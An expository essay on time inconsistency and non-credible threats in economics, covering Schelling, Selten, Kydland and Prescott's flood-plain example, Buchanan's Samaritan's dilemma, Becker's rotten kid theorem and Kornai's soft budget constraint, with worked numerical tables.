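# Soft budget constraints, the Samaritan's dilemma and punishments that cannot be credibly threatened

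## Why a threat can lose its force before it is needed

Governments, lenders, donors and regulators often announce that they will not help an organisation that gets into trouble, or that they will punish one that misbehaves. Carrying out such a threat can hurt the party that made it more than giving way would. A government that lets a large bank collapse may damage the whole economy, and a regulator that closes the only hospital in a district harms the patients it meant to protect. An organisation that sees this has reason to expect leniency and less reason to be careful. Economists have two main names for this problem. The Samaritan's dilemma, which James Buchanan described in 1975, concerns a helper who prefers to help whatever the recipient does. The soft budget constraint, János Kornai's term from 1979 and 1980, is an organisation's expectation that someone will cover its losses. A more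 recent question is whether the same reasoning applies to AI companies and to AI systems that people have come to depend on.

The enforcer is the party that makes the threat, and the entity is the party whose conduct the enforcer hopes to influence. A rescue is any act that spares the entity the announced consequence, such as a payment, a delay, a waiver or a lighter penalty. Ex ante means before the entity has chosen how to behave, and ex post means after the failure or misconduct has happened.

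### Threats, warnings and backward reasoning

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling defined a threat more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A person makes a threat when he says he will do something that he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. If he would want to do it, Schelling suggested calling the statement a "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may reasonably wonder whether he means it.

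In an earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling had argued that the threatener has no incentive to carry out such a threat, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself beforehand, because the threat itself can achieve his aim, while carrying it out only does damage. A threat is credible if the enforcer would still choose to carry it out when the time came. A commitment device is anything the enforcer arranges in advance to remove the option of rescue or make it unattractive.

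Game theorists took some years to build this into their mathematics. Their standard notion of a stable outcome was the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing only his own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, argues that Schelling's book was the link between John Nash's work of the early 1950s and the theory that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in the 1960s. Selten saw that a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat nobody would carry out. If the threat works, the player never has to act on it, so even a foolish threat leaves him no worse off. In 1965 Selten proposed requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. He later gave this requirement its present name, subgame perfection, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium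 Points in Extensive Games* (1975). When Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech*, described the achievement as excluding empty threats and promises.

In a game with a last move, we apply the test starting from the end. We first work out what the last player would do at each point where he might have to decide. Taking those choices as known, we then work out what the player before him would do, and so on back to the first move.

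### Building on a flood plain

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied this reasoning to government policy. Their example is a flood plain where, all things considered, it would be better if nobody built. Once houses stand there, however, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People would live elsewhere if they knew the government would never pay. Because they know it will, they build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

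Suppose the government announces that it will protect nobody, and people believe it and stay away. This is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody wants to build without protection and the government loses nothing by a policy it never has to apply. It fails Selten's test, because if people did build houses, the government would rather build the levees. Kydland and Prescott based the example on reasoning and offered no data with it. The background paper for their Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), retells it with tropical storms and makes its two conditions clear. Settlement must be a bad idea when the cost of protection is included, but protection must be worth its cost once people have settled.

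The general name for this is time inconsistency: the plan that is best ex ante is no longer the one the planner prefers ex post, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Kydland and Prescott demonstrate it with two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what private people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ for what the government does, and S for a measure of social welfare that everybody accepts. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives can no longer affect x₁, so it picks the policy at which

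∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government able to bind itself in the first period would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is the effect of expected policy on earlier behaviour, and the bracket is the effect of that behaviour on welfare. The two policies coincide only if at least one of these effects is zero. Neither is zero on the flood plain, because people build more houses there when they expect levees, and the extra houses lower welfare.

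Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs every future consequence of each decision, so the result does not depend on short-sighted politicians. It arises because, by the second date, private people have already made their earlier decisions and policy can no longer influence them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that the result does not require a conflict of aims between government and citizens either. Kydland and Prescott favoured rules that bind policy in advance. For floods, the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives a blunt version of such a rule, "no flood relief, period." A law against building the houses would also solve the problem, since in the original example they go up only because no law forbids them.

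### A worked example

A numerical example shows when a threat is credible and when it is worth making. Suppose an entity can spend 2 on care, which cuts its chance of failure from 50% to 10%. If it fails, it loses 10 if the enforcer stands aside and nothing if the enforcer rescues it. The enforcer loses L = 100 if it lets the entity fail and 30 if it rescues it.

| Entity's conduct | Enforcer's response to failure | Entity's expected cost | Enforcer's expected cost |
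|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Refuses rescue | 2 + 10% of 10 = 3 | 10% of 100 = 10 |
| No care | Refuses rescue | 50% of 10 = 5 | 50% of 100 = 50 |
| Care | Rescues | 2 | 10% of 30 = 3 |
| No care | Rescues | 0 | 50% of 30 = 15 |

An entity that believes it will get no help expects to lose 3 if it takes care and 5 if it doesn't, so it takes care. The enforcer then loses 10 on average. But once an entity has failed, the enforcer loses 100 if it refuses to help and 30 if it rescues, so it rescues whether or not the entity was careful. An entity that knows these figures expects to lose 2 if it takes care and 0 if it doesn't, so it takes no care. It fails half the time, and the enforcer loses 15 on average, which is 5 more than if it had been able to keep its word.

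The 5 is the difference between two effects of a rescue policy. If the entity's behaviour stayed the same, the policy would save the enforcer 70 in each failure, or 7 on average. But the policy also raises the chance of failure by 40 percentage points, and because each rescue costs 30, this adds 12 on average. By the time the enforcer decides, the entity has already chosen, so the enforcer considers the saving of 70 and has no reason to consider the 12. The 12 corresponds to the missing term in Kydland and Prescott's equation.

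Let L vary and keep everything else fixed. Three zones appear.

- If L is below 30, refusing is cheaper than rescuing even after the failure. The threat is credible without any further arrangement. In Schelling's vocabulary it is a warning.
- If L lies between 30 and 150, the enforcer would gain from a believed refusal but would not carry it out. The threat is worth making and nobody believes it.
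- If L is above 150, a believed refusal costs the enforcer more than 15 on average (10% of L), while rescuing a careless entity costs it 15. Rescue is better even ex ante, and the enforcer should not want to bind itself.

The top zone exists only because careful entities sometimes fail. Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that, for deterrence, no threat is too large unless it is so large that nobody believes it, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. That holds when the threatened party fully controls the outcome. But here one careful entity in ten fails anyway, and an enforcer that has bound itself to refuse rescue must then accept the loss of L. If care removed all risk, a binding refusal would lead to no loss and would beat rescue however large L was.

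The entity may take care even if it is not certain that rescue will be refused. Let q be the probability it assigns to being left to fail. Care reduces its expected loss by 40% of 10q, or 4q, and costs 2, so the entity takes care whenever q exceeds one half. If L = 100 and the entity knows the enforcer's figures, a commitment device must do more than create doubt. It must raise the cost of rescue by at least 70, or the enforcer will still prefer to pay. Schelling makes the same point about commitments in general, that a penalty too small to change the final choice deters nobody and is only a loss to the person who accepts it.

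### What the numbers leave out

The most important omission is the entity's own costs, since the zones count only the enforcer's losses. The entity bears a cost of 3 rather than 0 when it believes the enforcer will refuse. If the enforcer gave the entity's costs equal weight, refusal would be credible only below L = 20, and binding itself to refuse would be worthwhile only up to L = 120. Between 120 and 150, an enforcer that counts only its own losses may therefore want a commitment that makes the two parties together worse off. Losses to customers, workers and taxpayers count only to the extent that the enforcer treats them as its own, and a government facing an election may count them quite differently from a private lender.

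The enforcer also has just two policies, always refuse or always rescue. A binding lottery that refused slightly more than half the time would still produce care, at an average cost of about 6.5 when L is 100, and it would push the upper boundary to about 270. Such a lottery might be hard to make binding, because the enforcer would want to ignore a draw that required refusal.

L is fixed in the example, but in practice the entity may be able to influence it. Suppose L is 25, so the threat is credible and the entity expects a cost of 3. If the entity can raise L above 30 by making its own failure slightly more damaging to the enforcer, the threat stops being credible and the expected cost falls to zero. Schelling cites a budgetary version that Arthur Smithies named "coercive deficiency", in which an agency spends its annual allowance so early in the year that nobody can refuse it more money.

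Finally, the two parties meet only once. An enforcer that expects to face many entities might accept a loss of 100 today to make its later threats believable, and Schelling thought this a real source of credibility. Selten's chain-store paradox, which the economics website Econlib uses to illustrate subgame perfection, shows that repetition alone may not be enough. A firm with branches in many towns threatens a price war against any local rival. In the last town it has no future reputation to protect, so it does not fight. Everyone can foresee this, so the firm has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. The argument assumes a known last town and perfect foresight.

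### Moral hazard, bluffing and changes of mind

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. In the example, the entity's carelessness is moral hazard, and the enforcer's inability to hold to its refusal is time inconsistency. Either can occur without the other. Fabian (2024) studied a 2021 reform of the US National Flood Insurance Program that tied premiums more closely to flood risk. Using records of every taxed parcel of land in Florida and North Carolina, he found that higher premiums reduced new building, which suggests that cheap cover had encouraged it. This problem could arise without anyone making a threat and abandoning it, because the programme had offered cover on generous terms. Pricing the cover closer to risk reduced the problem, but it would not help an enforcer that has promised no cover and will pay anyway.

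Bluffing depends on what entities do not know. An enforcer might persuade them that L is only 20, so that they take care, and then quietly rescue the one in ten that still fail. The enforcer's average cost would be 3, the lowest of its four expected costs in the table. The bluff would probably stop working once others saw a rescue. Time inconsistency, by contrast, requires no deception and is most severe when everyone has the same accurate figures.

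This problem also differs from a change of mind, which may happen because a new government cares more about jobs than its predecessor did, or because a failure does more harm than anyone expected. In the example, the enforcer prefers losing 30 to losing 100 throughout, and both parties know this from the start.

### Weak and predatory principals

Time inconsistency can also harm the party that acts first. Kydland and Prescott's second example is patents. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise inventors a period of monopoly. Once it exists, everyone but the inventor would be better off if anyone could copy it freely. An inventor who expects the government to allow free copying will not invest.

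János Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), distinguish the two situations by who exploits whom. The principal sets the conditions and the agent acts under them. A "predatory" principal exploits the agent after the agent has acted, as a government does when it withdraws patent protection once the inventor has spent the money. A "weak" principal is exploited by the agent, as a government is when it will build levees for settlers. The enforcer in the worked example is weak in this sense whenever L is above 30, however rich or powerful it is.

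The two cases differ in who would welcome a binding promise. Inventors want the government to bind itself and will lobby for it. An entity facing a weak principal loses from such a promise because its expected cost rises from 0 to 3, so it will probably oppose any commitment device or look for a way around it.

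## The Samaritan's dilemma

James Buchanan's essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* describes a game between two people. The weak principal, or enforcer, is a Samaritan who chooses whether to help. The entity is the recipient, whom Buchanan called a parasite and who chooses whether to work. Buchanan thought that many social problems of his time were symptoms of a single illness, and he used the game to describe it. The essay first appeared in Edmund Phelps's collection *Altruism, Morality, and Economic Theory* (1975), which grew out of a March 1972 conference, and *The Independent Review* reprinted it in autumn 2025.

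### The active and the passive Samaritan

Buchanan ranked the four possible outcomes for each person from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces the ranks for the "active" version, in which the Samaritan has already made it known that she wants to help. The first number in each cell is her rank and the second is the recipient's.

| Active Samaritan | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
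|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the recipient works, the Samaritan prefers helping (4) to refusing (2). If he doesn't work, she prefers helping (3) to refusing (1). So she helps whatever he does. The recipient prefers working (2) to not working (1) if she refuses, but prefers not working (4) to working (3) if she helps. He knows she will help, so he doesn't work, and she gets 3 and he gets 4. Sescon points out that it makes no difference who moves first.

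In the "passive" version, the recipient's conduct prompts the gift. The Samaritan wants to help only if the recipient is not working, because otherwise he can manage without her money and she would rather keep it. The ranks below reflect these preferences and leave the recipient's unchanged.

| Passive Samaritan | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
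| Samaritan refuses | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now her best reply depends on what he does. She does better to refuse if he works (4 against 3) and to help if he doesn't (2 against 1). His best replies are the same as before, so there are two Nash equilibria: she refuses and he works, or she helps and he is idle. She prefers the first and he prefers the second. Whoever can move first and stick to that choice gets the equilibrium he or she prefers. Sescon likens this to the Hawk-Dove game, which economists use to model conflicts where each side wants the other to back down, and compares the Samaritan to someone facing a ransom demand. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same structure, with the settlers moving first.

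The two Samaritans need different commitments. A passive Samaritan who could bind herself never to help would get her best outcome, because the recipient would work. An active Samaritan who did the same would get only 2, which is worse than the 3 she gets by helping him while he stays idle. She needs to promise to help him only if he works. He would then get 3 by working and 1 by staying idle, so he would work. But if he stayed idle anyway, she would get 3 by helping and 1 by refusing, so she would help.

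Schmidtchen (1999), in *To Help or not to Help*, calls the dilemma "basically a time-inconsistency problem", and the tables support this if the Samaritan decides after seeing what the recipient has done. Her best plan in advance includes a refusal that she would not carry out later. If both chose at the same time, she would have no later chance to abandon her plan, though an active Samaritan would still help an idle man.

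When L is 200, the earlier numerical example also matches Buchanan's rankings for the active Samaritan and the recipient. The enforcer's expected cost is 3 if it rescues a careful entity, 15 if it rescues a careless one, 20 if it refuses a careful one and 100 if it refuses a careless one. The enforcer should not want to bind itself to refuse every rescue in this case, but it would gain from binding itself to rescue only careful entities, if it could observe care. The entity would then take care, at a cost of 2 instead of 5, and the enforcer would lose only 3 on average.

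### Strategic courage

Buchanan proposed that the Samaritan refuse to help and accept the consequences for a while. Suppose the two people meet every month, and she has been helping while he stays idle. This month she refuses, so he goes hungry and she drops from 3 to 1. If hunger drives him to work, she can start helping again on condition that he keeps working, and she then gets 4. If the ranks are treated as amounts, she loses 2 once and gains 1 in every later month, so she is ahead from the third month of his work. Buchanan called the willingness to accept that early loss strategic courage.

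An essay on the economics website ProMarket describes two ways of finding this courage. The Samaritan may weigh the present pain of refusing help against the future benefit of a recipient who works. Or she may follow what Buchanan called an ethic of personal responsibility, and help only people who make an effort because she believes that is right.

The calculation is fragile because the recipient has reason to keep working only if he expects the Samaritan to refuse again should he stop, and when he stops she faces the same choice between 3 and 1. If both know which month will be the last, the reasoning of Selten's chain-store paradox applies. Her threat to refuse isn't credible in the last month, and therefore isn't credible in any earlier month. Schmidtchen concluded that punishment in a repeated game fails as a solution, and that of the remedies he considered, only delegating the decision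 to an agent works. The ethic of responsibility doesn't have this weakness, because it changes how the Samaritan ranks the outcomes. If she finds it worse to help an idle man than to let him go hungry, she is giving a warning, in Schelling's sense, when she says she will refuse.

Buchanan doubted that many people still had either kind of courage. He thought they had become "soft" and compared only the short-term costs and benefits of each decision. As Sescon quotes him, modern people may be "too compassionate" for their own well-being or that of an orderly and productive society. Growing affluence was one of several explanations he gave. Marciano (2023), in *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, calls the essay pessimistic and connects its tone with Buchanan's low opinion of Western societies at the time. The tables do not depend on that opinion, because anyone who ranks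 the outcomes as the active Samaritan does will help an idle recipient, whether that ranking comes from softness, wealth or ordinary decency.

Buchanan found the same pattern outside charity. ProMarket gives the example of someone who pays for a public good and wants to exclude people who use it without paying. If building and policing a fence costs more than exclusion would bring in, she lets them use it. Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty*, also from 1975, has a chapter on the corresponding problem in punishment.

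### Three problems it resembles

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In Buchanan's active game, only the Samaritan has a choice that is best whatever the other player does, since the recipient would work if she refused to help. The outcome they reach, 3, 4, is the recipient's favourite. He would therefore not sign an enforceable agreement to work, which would lower his payoff from 4 to 3, whereas two prisoners would both sign one to keep silent.

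Many summaries, including one on Econlib, present the dilemma as ordinary moral hazard, which describes only the recipient's incentives. An insurer can charge a careless motorist a deductible on every claim and will enforce it, but a Samaritan would waive the deductible when she saw that the recipient could not pay.

Buchanan's table does not support a third reading, that charity harms the people who receive it. FEE's *The Samaritan's Dilemma and the Welfare State* (1991), for instance, asks whether aid is likely to increase the number of people who need it and worsen their condition. That can happen, but in the table the recipient gets 4, and the Samaritan falls short of her best outcome. ProMarket makes the same correction, and adds that Buchanan was troubled by the inequality between someone who gives and someone who makes no effort in return. The recipient would lose as well only if he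 misjudged his own interests or if his present choices harmed him later.

### Whether kindness is the cause

Dughera and Marciano (2022) note in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* that Buchanan made no assumption about why Samaritans help. When they added altruism to his model, they found that it produced the dilemma only if the Samaritan also disliked helping someone who does nothing in return.

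This can be checked with a simple formula, much cruder than a full model, that uses the recipient's ranks as a measure of his welfare. The Samaritan values each unit of his welfare at a, the gift costs her g, and she feels an extra displeasure d when she helps a man who isn't working. Her payoff is a times his welfare, minus g if she helps, and minus a further d if she helps while he is idle. The table sets a at 4 throughout.

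| Outcome | g = 1, d = 0 | g = 1, d = 5 | g = 5, d = 5 | g = 8, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She helps, he works | 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| She helps, he is idle | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| She refuses, he works | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| She refuses, he is idle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With altruism alone, in the first column, the Samaritan's favourite outcome is to help an idle man, because he is happiest that way and she shares his happiness. Buchanan's ranking requires d to be larger than a, as in the second column, where the order is exactly the active Samaritan's. Dughera and Marciano's claim therefore holds for Buchanan's own table. Raising the cost of the gift to 5 produces the passive Samaritan. At a cost of 8, she prefers not to help, whatever he does, and the dilemma disappears.

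The last three columns, read from right to left, suggest how affluence could matter without any decline in character. If a gift feels like a smaller sacrifice as people grow richer, but a hungry neighbour distresses them as much as ever, a Samaritan who once routinely refused would become a passive Samaritan and then an active one. This is only a possible mechanism. If richer people also became more annoyed by idleness, d would rise and could cancel the effect.

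Dughera and Marciano also found that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. In the second column, refusing an idle man lowers the Samaritan's payoff by 6, from 10 to 4. If he reforms, she gains 1 each time, as her payoff rises from 10 to 11. If a rises from 4 to 4.5, the loss from refusing grows to 7.5 and the gain from reform shrinks to 0.5. Once a passes 5, she gains nothing from his going to work.

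A less kind Samaritan can credibly threaten to refuse help to an idle man. If a is 1.5, g is 1 and d is 5, she gets 3.5 from helping a man who works, nothing from helping an idle man and 1.5 from refusing him. A recipient who moves first will therefore work, and she gets the outcome she likes best, which the kinder Samaritan in the second column does not. The recipient gets 3 instead of 4. Alger and Weibull, in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, similarly find that altruism can make the outcome better or worse, depending on which of several standard games is played.

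### Whether anything has gone wrong

Marciano (2022), in *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective*, concludes that the situation is "not a dilemma at all", because both players are satisfied and need each other. Above a certain level of altruism, they reach the outcome Buchanan complained about, but this outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

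The efficiency claim holds in both of Buchanan's tables. A recipient who stays idle and gets help has his best possible outcome, so any change would hurt him, whatever the Samaritan feels. Her altruism determines whether they reach that outcome. In the formula above, with g at 1 and d at 5, they reach it once a exceeds 2.

It is harder to accept that nothing has gone wrong. Pareto efficiency is a weak standard that even an arrangement giving one person everything can meet. Buchanan objected to the asymmetry between the two people, which efficiency doesn't measure. "Satisfied" also covers two different states. When a is between 2 and 5, the Samaritan would not change her own choice, but she would still prefer that the recipient worked. She is content with his idleness only when a is above 5. Marciano also takes the rules of the game as given, and says that players who could reconsider them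 might avoid the outcome.

Ranks also do not show how much each person gains or loses. In the earlier numerical example, an entity that expects rescue would lose 2 by taking care, while the enforcer would save 12. If the enforcer could observe care and pay for it, a payment of 3 would leave both better off. The careless outcome is efficient only if no such payment is possible.

Sescon objects that the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's own effort. His example is a farmer who works four hours a day and doesn't produce quite enough to eat. If someone gives him just enough food to cover the shortfall, he keeps working four hours. If they give him more than that, he cuts back to two. If he has unused land and they give him a tractor and training, he works eight hours, because the help makes each hour more productive. If he gets a tractor but has no extra land, he may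 rent the tractor out and work less.

When help and effort are complements, the recipient's two ranks in the top row of the active table swap. He now gets 4 by working with help and 3 by being idle with help, so he works, and both people get their best outcome. Sescon's claim therefore holds, though it is nearly true by definition, since help counts as a substitute when it leads the recipient to work less. The claim is useful because it directs attention to the kind of help, which an outsider can observe more easily than anyone's preferences. Substitution isn't sufficient for a dilemma, however. Sescon lists twelve pairings of Samaritans and recipients, and only Buchanan's two are dilemmas. In some of the others, the recipient would be idle with or without help, so he is not exploiting anybody. In data on Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and remittances were generally associated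 with less work, but with more work among people who already worked hard.

Sescon also argues that a Samaritan who moves first can avoid the dilemma by choosing the size of her gift carefully. On the farm, she would give only enough food to cover the shortfall. This works if the farmer believes she will stop there. If he cut his hours to two anyway and ran short again, a Samaritan with the active ranks would want to cover the new shortfall too, and a farmer who foresaw this would cut his hours.

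### The rotten kid

In the 1970s the economist Gary Becker reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about help within families. His rotten kid theorem holds that even a completely selfish child will act in the whole family's interest if a caring parent shares out its income afterwards.

Suppose a parent has an income of 80 and her child has 20. She cares equally about both of them, so she gives him 30 and each has 50. Now suppose the child could take an extra 10 for himself, at a cost of 20 to his parent. The family's total would fall to 90, she would divide it equally, and he would end up with 45, so he does not take the money. If he could instead give up 5 of his own income to raise hers by 15, he would do so, because the total would rise to 110 and his share to 55. The parent does not need threats, because her predictable generosity, which would be a weakness in Buchanan's game, makes his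 income depend on hers.

The theorem holds only if the parent moves last and the only thing to divide is money in a single period. Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull (1988) and Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman (1990) showed that it fails when the child can spend first and ask for help later.

In an example with two periods and no interest, the child has 60 to spread over both periods. The parent also has 60, and she spends money on herself only in the second period. The child's well-being is his spending in the first period multiplied by his spending in the second, so he does best by dividing any given total evenly. The parent's well-being is the child's well-being multiplied by her own spending. In the second period, she therefore splits whatever the two of them have left equally between them, unless the child already has more than she does.

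If no help were possible, the child would spend 30 in each period. Because he expects his parent to share, he spends all 60 in the first period. She then splits her 60 with him, and each has 30. If he saved 20, the two would have 80 in the second period and he would get 40, only 10 more than if he had saved nothing, so his parent's generosity acts as a 50% tax on his savings.

| Arrangement | Child now | Child later | Parent | Child's well-being | Parent's well-being |
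|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help possible | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 54,000 |
| Parent shares afterwards | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 54,000 |
| Binding gift of 20 and no more | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 |
| Binding gift of 30 and no more | 45 | 45 | 30 | 2,025 | 60,750 |

The child's overspending cancels the parent's entire gain from being able to help. Her well-being is 54,000 when she shares afterwards, the same as if she could never help. She would most like to give 20 and nothing afterwards, but the child prefers the arrangement he can exploit. A binding gift of 30 would be better for both of them, because she would give the same amount as she ends up giving anyway and he would spread the money evenly instead of spending too much too soon.

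The version with saving is wasteful, unlike Buchanan's table, because the child could be better off without any loss to his parent. Marciano's efficiency result therefore doesn't carry over to it. The child also has a reason to welcome some commitments in this version, and would agree to a firm limit of 30 but not to one of 20.

An early gift can replace a firm limit only if it is large enough. Suppose the parent gives the child 20 at the start and can still give more later. The child now has 80. He spends 60 and saves 20, which is less than his parent's 40, so she gives him another 10. Each then has 30 in the second period, as they would have without the early gift. If she gives 25 at the start, he does better by dividing his 85 evenly. Spending 42.5 in each period gives him a well-being of about 1,806, slightly more than the 1,800 he would get by overspending. She keeps 35, which is less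 than he has saved, so she gives nothing more. Her well-being is about 63,200, close to the best she could hope for.

The drawback of the early gift is that it removes Becker's discipline. Suppose the child unexpectedly has a chance in the second period to gain 5 at a cost of 15 to his parent. If she were still going to share, their joint 60 would fall to 50 and his half from 30 to 25, so he would refuse. After the early gift she shares nothing, so he takes the 5. Late help gives the child reason to protect his parent's income but also to waste his own, and early help can reverse both incentives.

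*Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2006) generalises this into a rule about who should move first. An altruist who moves first, and keeps to her decision, can get the outcome she would choose if she controlled everything, but only if the selfish person's actions affect his own payoff alone, at least for small changes. Saving meets that condition, which is why a binding gift of 20 gives the parent her favourite plan. Taking money from the parent does not meet it. An altruist who moves last can get her favourite outcome only if the selfish person cannot manipulate the price of his own payoff, which is the amount she must give up to make him better off by a given amount. In Becker's case that price is fixed, because each unit of the parent's money gives the child one unit of income. A child who arrives penniless in the second period has lowered the price, because each unit the parent gives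 him now does more good. Dijkstra adds that when an altruist who moves last does not get her favourite outcome, the result is not Pareto-efficient either.

A parent who doesn't know what her child will earn cannot work out in advance that 25 is the right gift. *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* (2011) adds uncertainty to a relationship with no final period. In one of its equilibria, the richer person waits to give until the recipient cannot spend more without help, because she can then control how much he consumes. The recipient can still foresee the help, so the Samaritan's dilemma remains, and the resulting distortions in saving feed back over time.

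## The soft budget constraint

János Kornai saw a similar problem in the state-owned firms of socialist Hungary. In 1968 the government stopped giving most firms compulsory output targets and told them to earn profits instead. During the 1970s Kornai noticed that firms which lost money year after year stayed open because the state always found some way to cover their losses. Firms therefore faced little penalty for failing to make a profit. Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, dates his first statement of the idea to 1976, and he developed it in his book *Economics of Shortage* (1980).

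In textbook economics, a budget constraint is the limit that a household's income and savings place on its spending. Kornai called a firm's budget constraint hard if the firm must ultimately pay its costs out of its sales. Such a firm can borrow, but only from lenders who will stop lending if it cannot repay. The constraint is soft if the firm can count on someone else to cover any shortfall.

### Profits before and after the state stepped in

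Kornai and Ágnes Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, tested the idea on the accounts of all Hungary's state firms from 1975 to 1980, of which there were 1,636 in the last year. They calculated each firm's "original" profit, which is what it would have earned that year without taxes or subsidies, and compared it with what the firm had after taxes and subsidies. In 1980, subsidies came to 1.09 times the firms' total original profit and taxes to 1.28 times.

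| Profit in 1980 | Firms making a loss | Firms with profits above 30% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.02% | 168 |
| On the official balance sheet | 2.32% | 68 |
| After all taxes and subsidies | 0.18% | 8 |

Nearly a quarter of the firms lost money before the state intervened, and almost none did afterwards. Firms with bigger losses tended to get more help, while the most profitable firms gave up the most. The state was thus a weak principal towards loss-making firms and a predatory one towards profitable ones.

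A firm's original profitability was a poor predictor of its final profitability. In 1980 the correlation between the two across the economy was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. In industry it was practically zero. State farms were an exception, at 0.73. Kornai and Matits suggested that cooperatives and private plots, which dominated Hungarian agriculture and were run with profit in mind, influenced how the state treated its own farms.

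Profit also had little to do with survival. For every 100 firms that operated throughout the period, the state closed or merged only 6.5, although more than a fifth of firms had persistently negative original profits. The firms that disappeared were mostly not the weak ones. In light industry, those that the state was about to close or merge in 1978 had an average original profitability of 21.5%, against 8.8% for the survivors. Even workers' "profit share" bonus generally followed their wages rather than the firm's profits, and many loss-making firms paid it.

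Kornai and Matits also concluded that investment did not depend on earlier profits. Their figures support this for original profit, where every correlation is close to zero, but less well for profit after taxes and subsidies, where one correlation reaches 0.30. With well over a thousand firms, that is too large to be chance. It only slightly weakens the main argument, because the money a firm had left to invest depended heavily on what the state had given it or taken away.

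Levelling alone does not prove that budget constraints were soft. The state set many prices, so an efficient firm could show a loss because its official price was too low. Kornai and Matits warned against reading original profit as a measure of efficiency. They also accepted that moderate redistribution under clear, fixed rules might leave a budget constraint hard. They thought Hungary was far beyond that point, because it had hundreds of different taxes and subsidies and kept changing the rules, often after lobbying by firms. The Communist Party leader Ferenc Havasi conceded part of the case in *Development of Economic Control* (1984), writing that the budget took income from successful firms and spent much of it on keeping uneconomic ones going.

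The result surprised Kornai and Matits, who had expected budget constraints to be somewhat harder after the 1968 reform. Officials had promised stricter financial discipline in the late 1970s, but the 1980 accounts showed no shift toward it.

### What a firm does when it expects rescue

When the price of steel rises, a firm that has to pay for steel out of its sales will look for a cheaper material or a way to use less. A firm whose subsidy rises with its costs has less reason to do so, and its manager may do better by spending the time lobbying the ministry for a larger subsidy.

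Bad investments can also become attractive to a firm that expects to be rescued. For example, suppose a machine costs 100 and will bring in either 140 or 40, with equal chances. It loses 10 on average, so a firm that bears its own losses will not buy it. If the state covers any loss and lets the firm keep any gain, the firm makes 20 on average, so it buys the machine.

The effect depends on how the state treats gains as well as losses. If it took half of every gain and covered half of every loss, the firm would expect to lose 5 and would still refuse the machine. If it took every gain and covered every loss, as the Hungarian system came close to doing for some firms, profit would give the manager no reason to choose either way. The manager would decide based on other aims, and Kornai thought that managers of socialist firms generally wanted their firms to grow. *The Kornai effect and soft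 budget constraints* (1995) finds that soft budgets raise a firm's demand for inputs only under certain conditions, which differ according to whether the rate of subsidy is fixed, random or open to the firm's influence.

Kornai connected this demand for inputs with the shortages that socialist economies were notorious for. When firms worry little about cost, they order more steel, machines and labour than the economy can supply. Suppliers then make them wait, and firms that cannot rely on deliveries hoard materials, which makes the wait longer for everyone else. Gomulka (1985) criticised and restated the argument in *Kornai's Soft Budget Constraint and the Shortage Phenomenon*. One difficulty with the argument is that excessive demand may cause inflation rather than queues if suppliers can raise their prices. Soft budgets explain shortages best when the state also holds prices down.

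### The definition

In their 2003 article, Kornai, Maskin and Roland say that a soft budget constraint requires two organisations. The first is supposed to cover its spending from its own revenue and wealth, and would have to cut back or close if it kept running a deficit. The second is ready to cover all or part of that deficit. The first must also expect this support, and the expectation must affect its behaviour.

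The last requirement means that nobody can measure softness just by counting rescues. A bank that takes large risks because it expects the government to save it has a soft budget constraint, even if it is lucky and never needs saving. Kornai and Matits had already described softness as a pattern of behaviour that grows out of the experience of many firms over a long time, and they thought it pointless to call one firm's constraint soft in one year and another's hard in the next. Softness depends roughly on how likely a firm thinks it is that losses will force it to close, which was q in the earlier numerical example.

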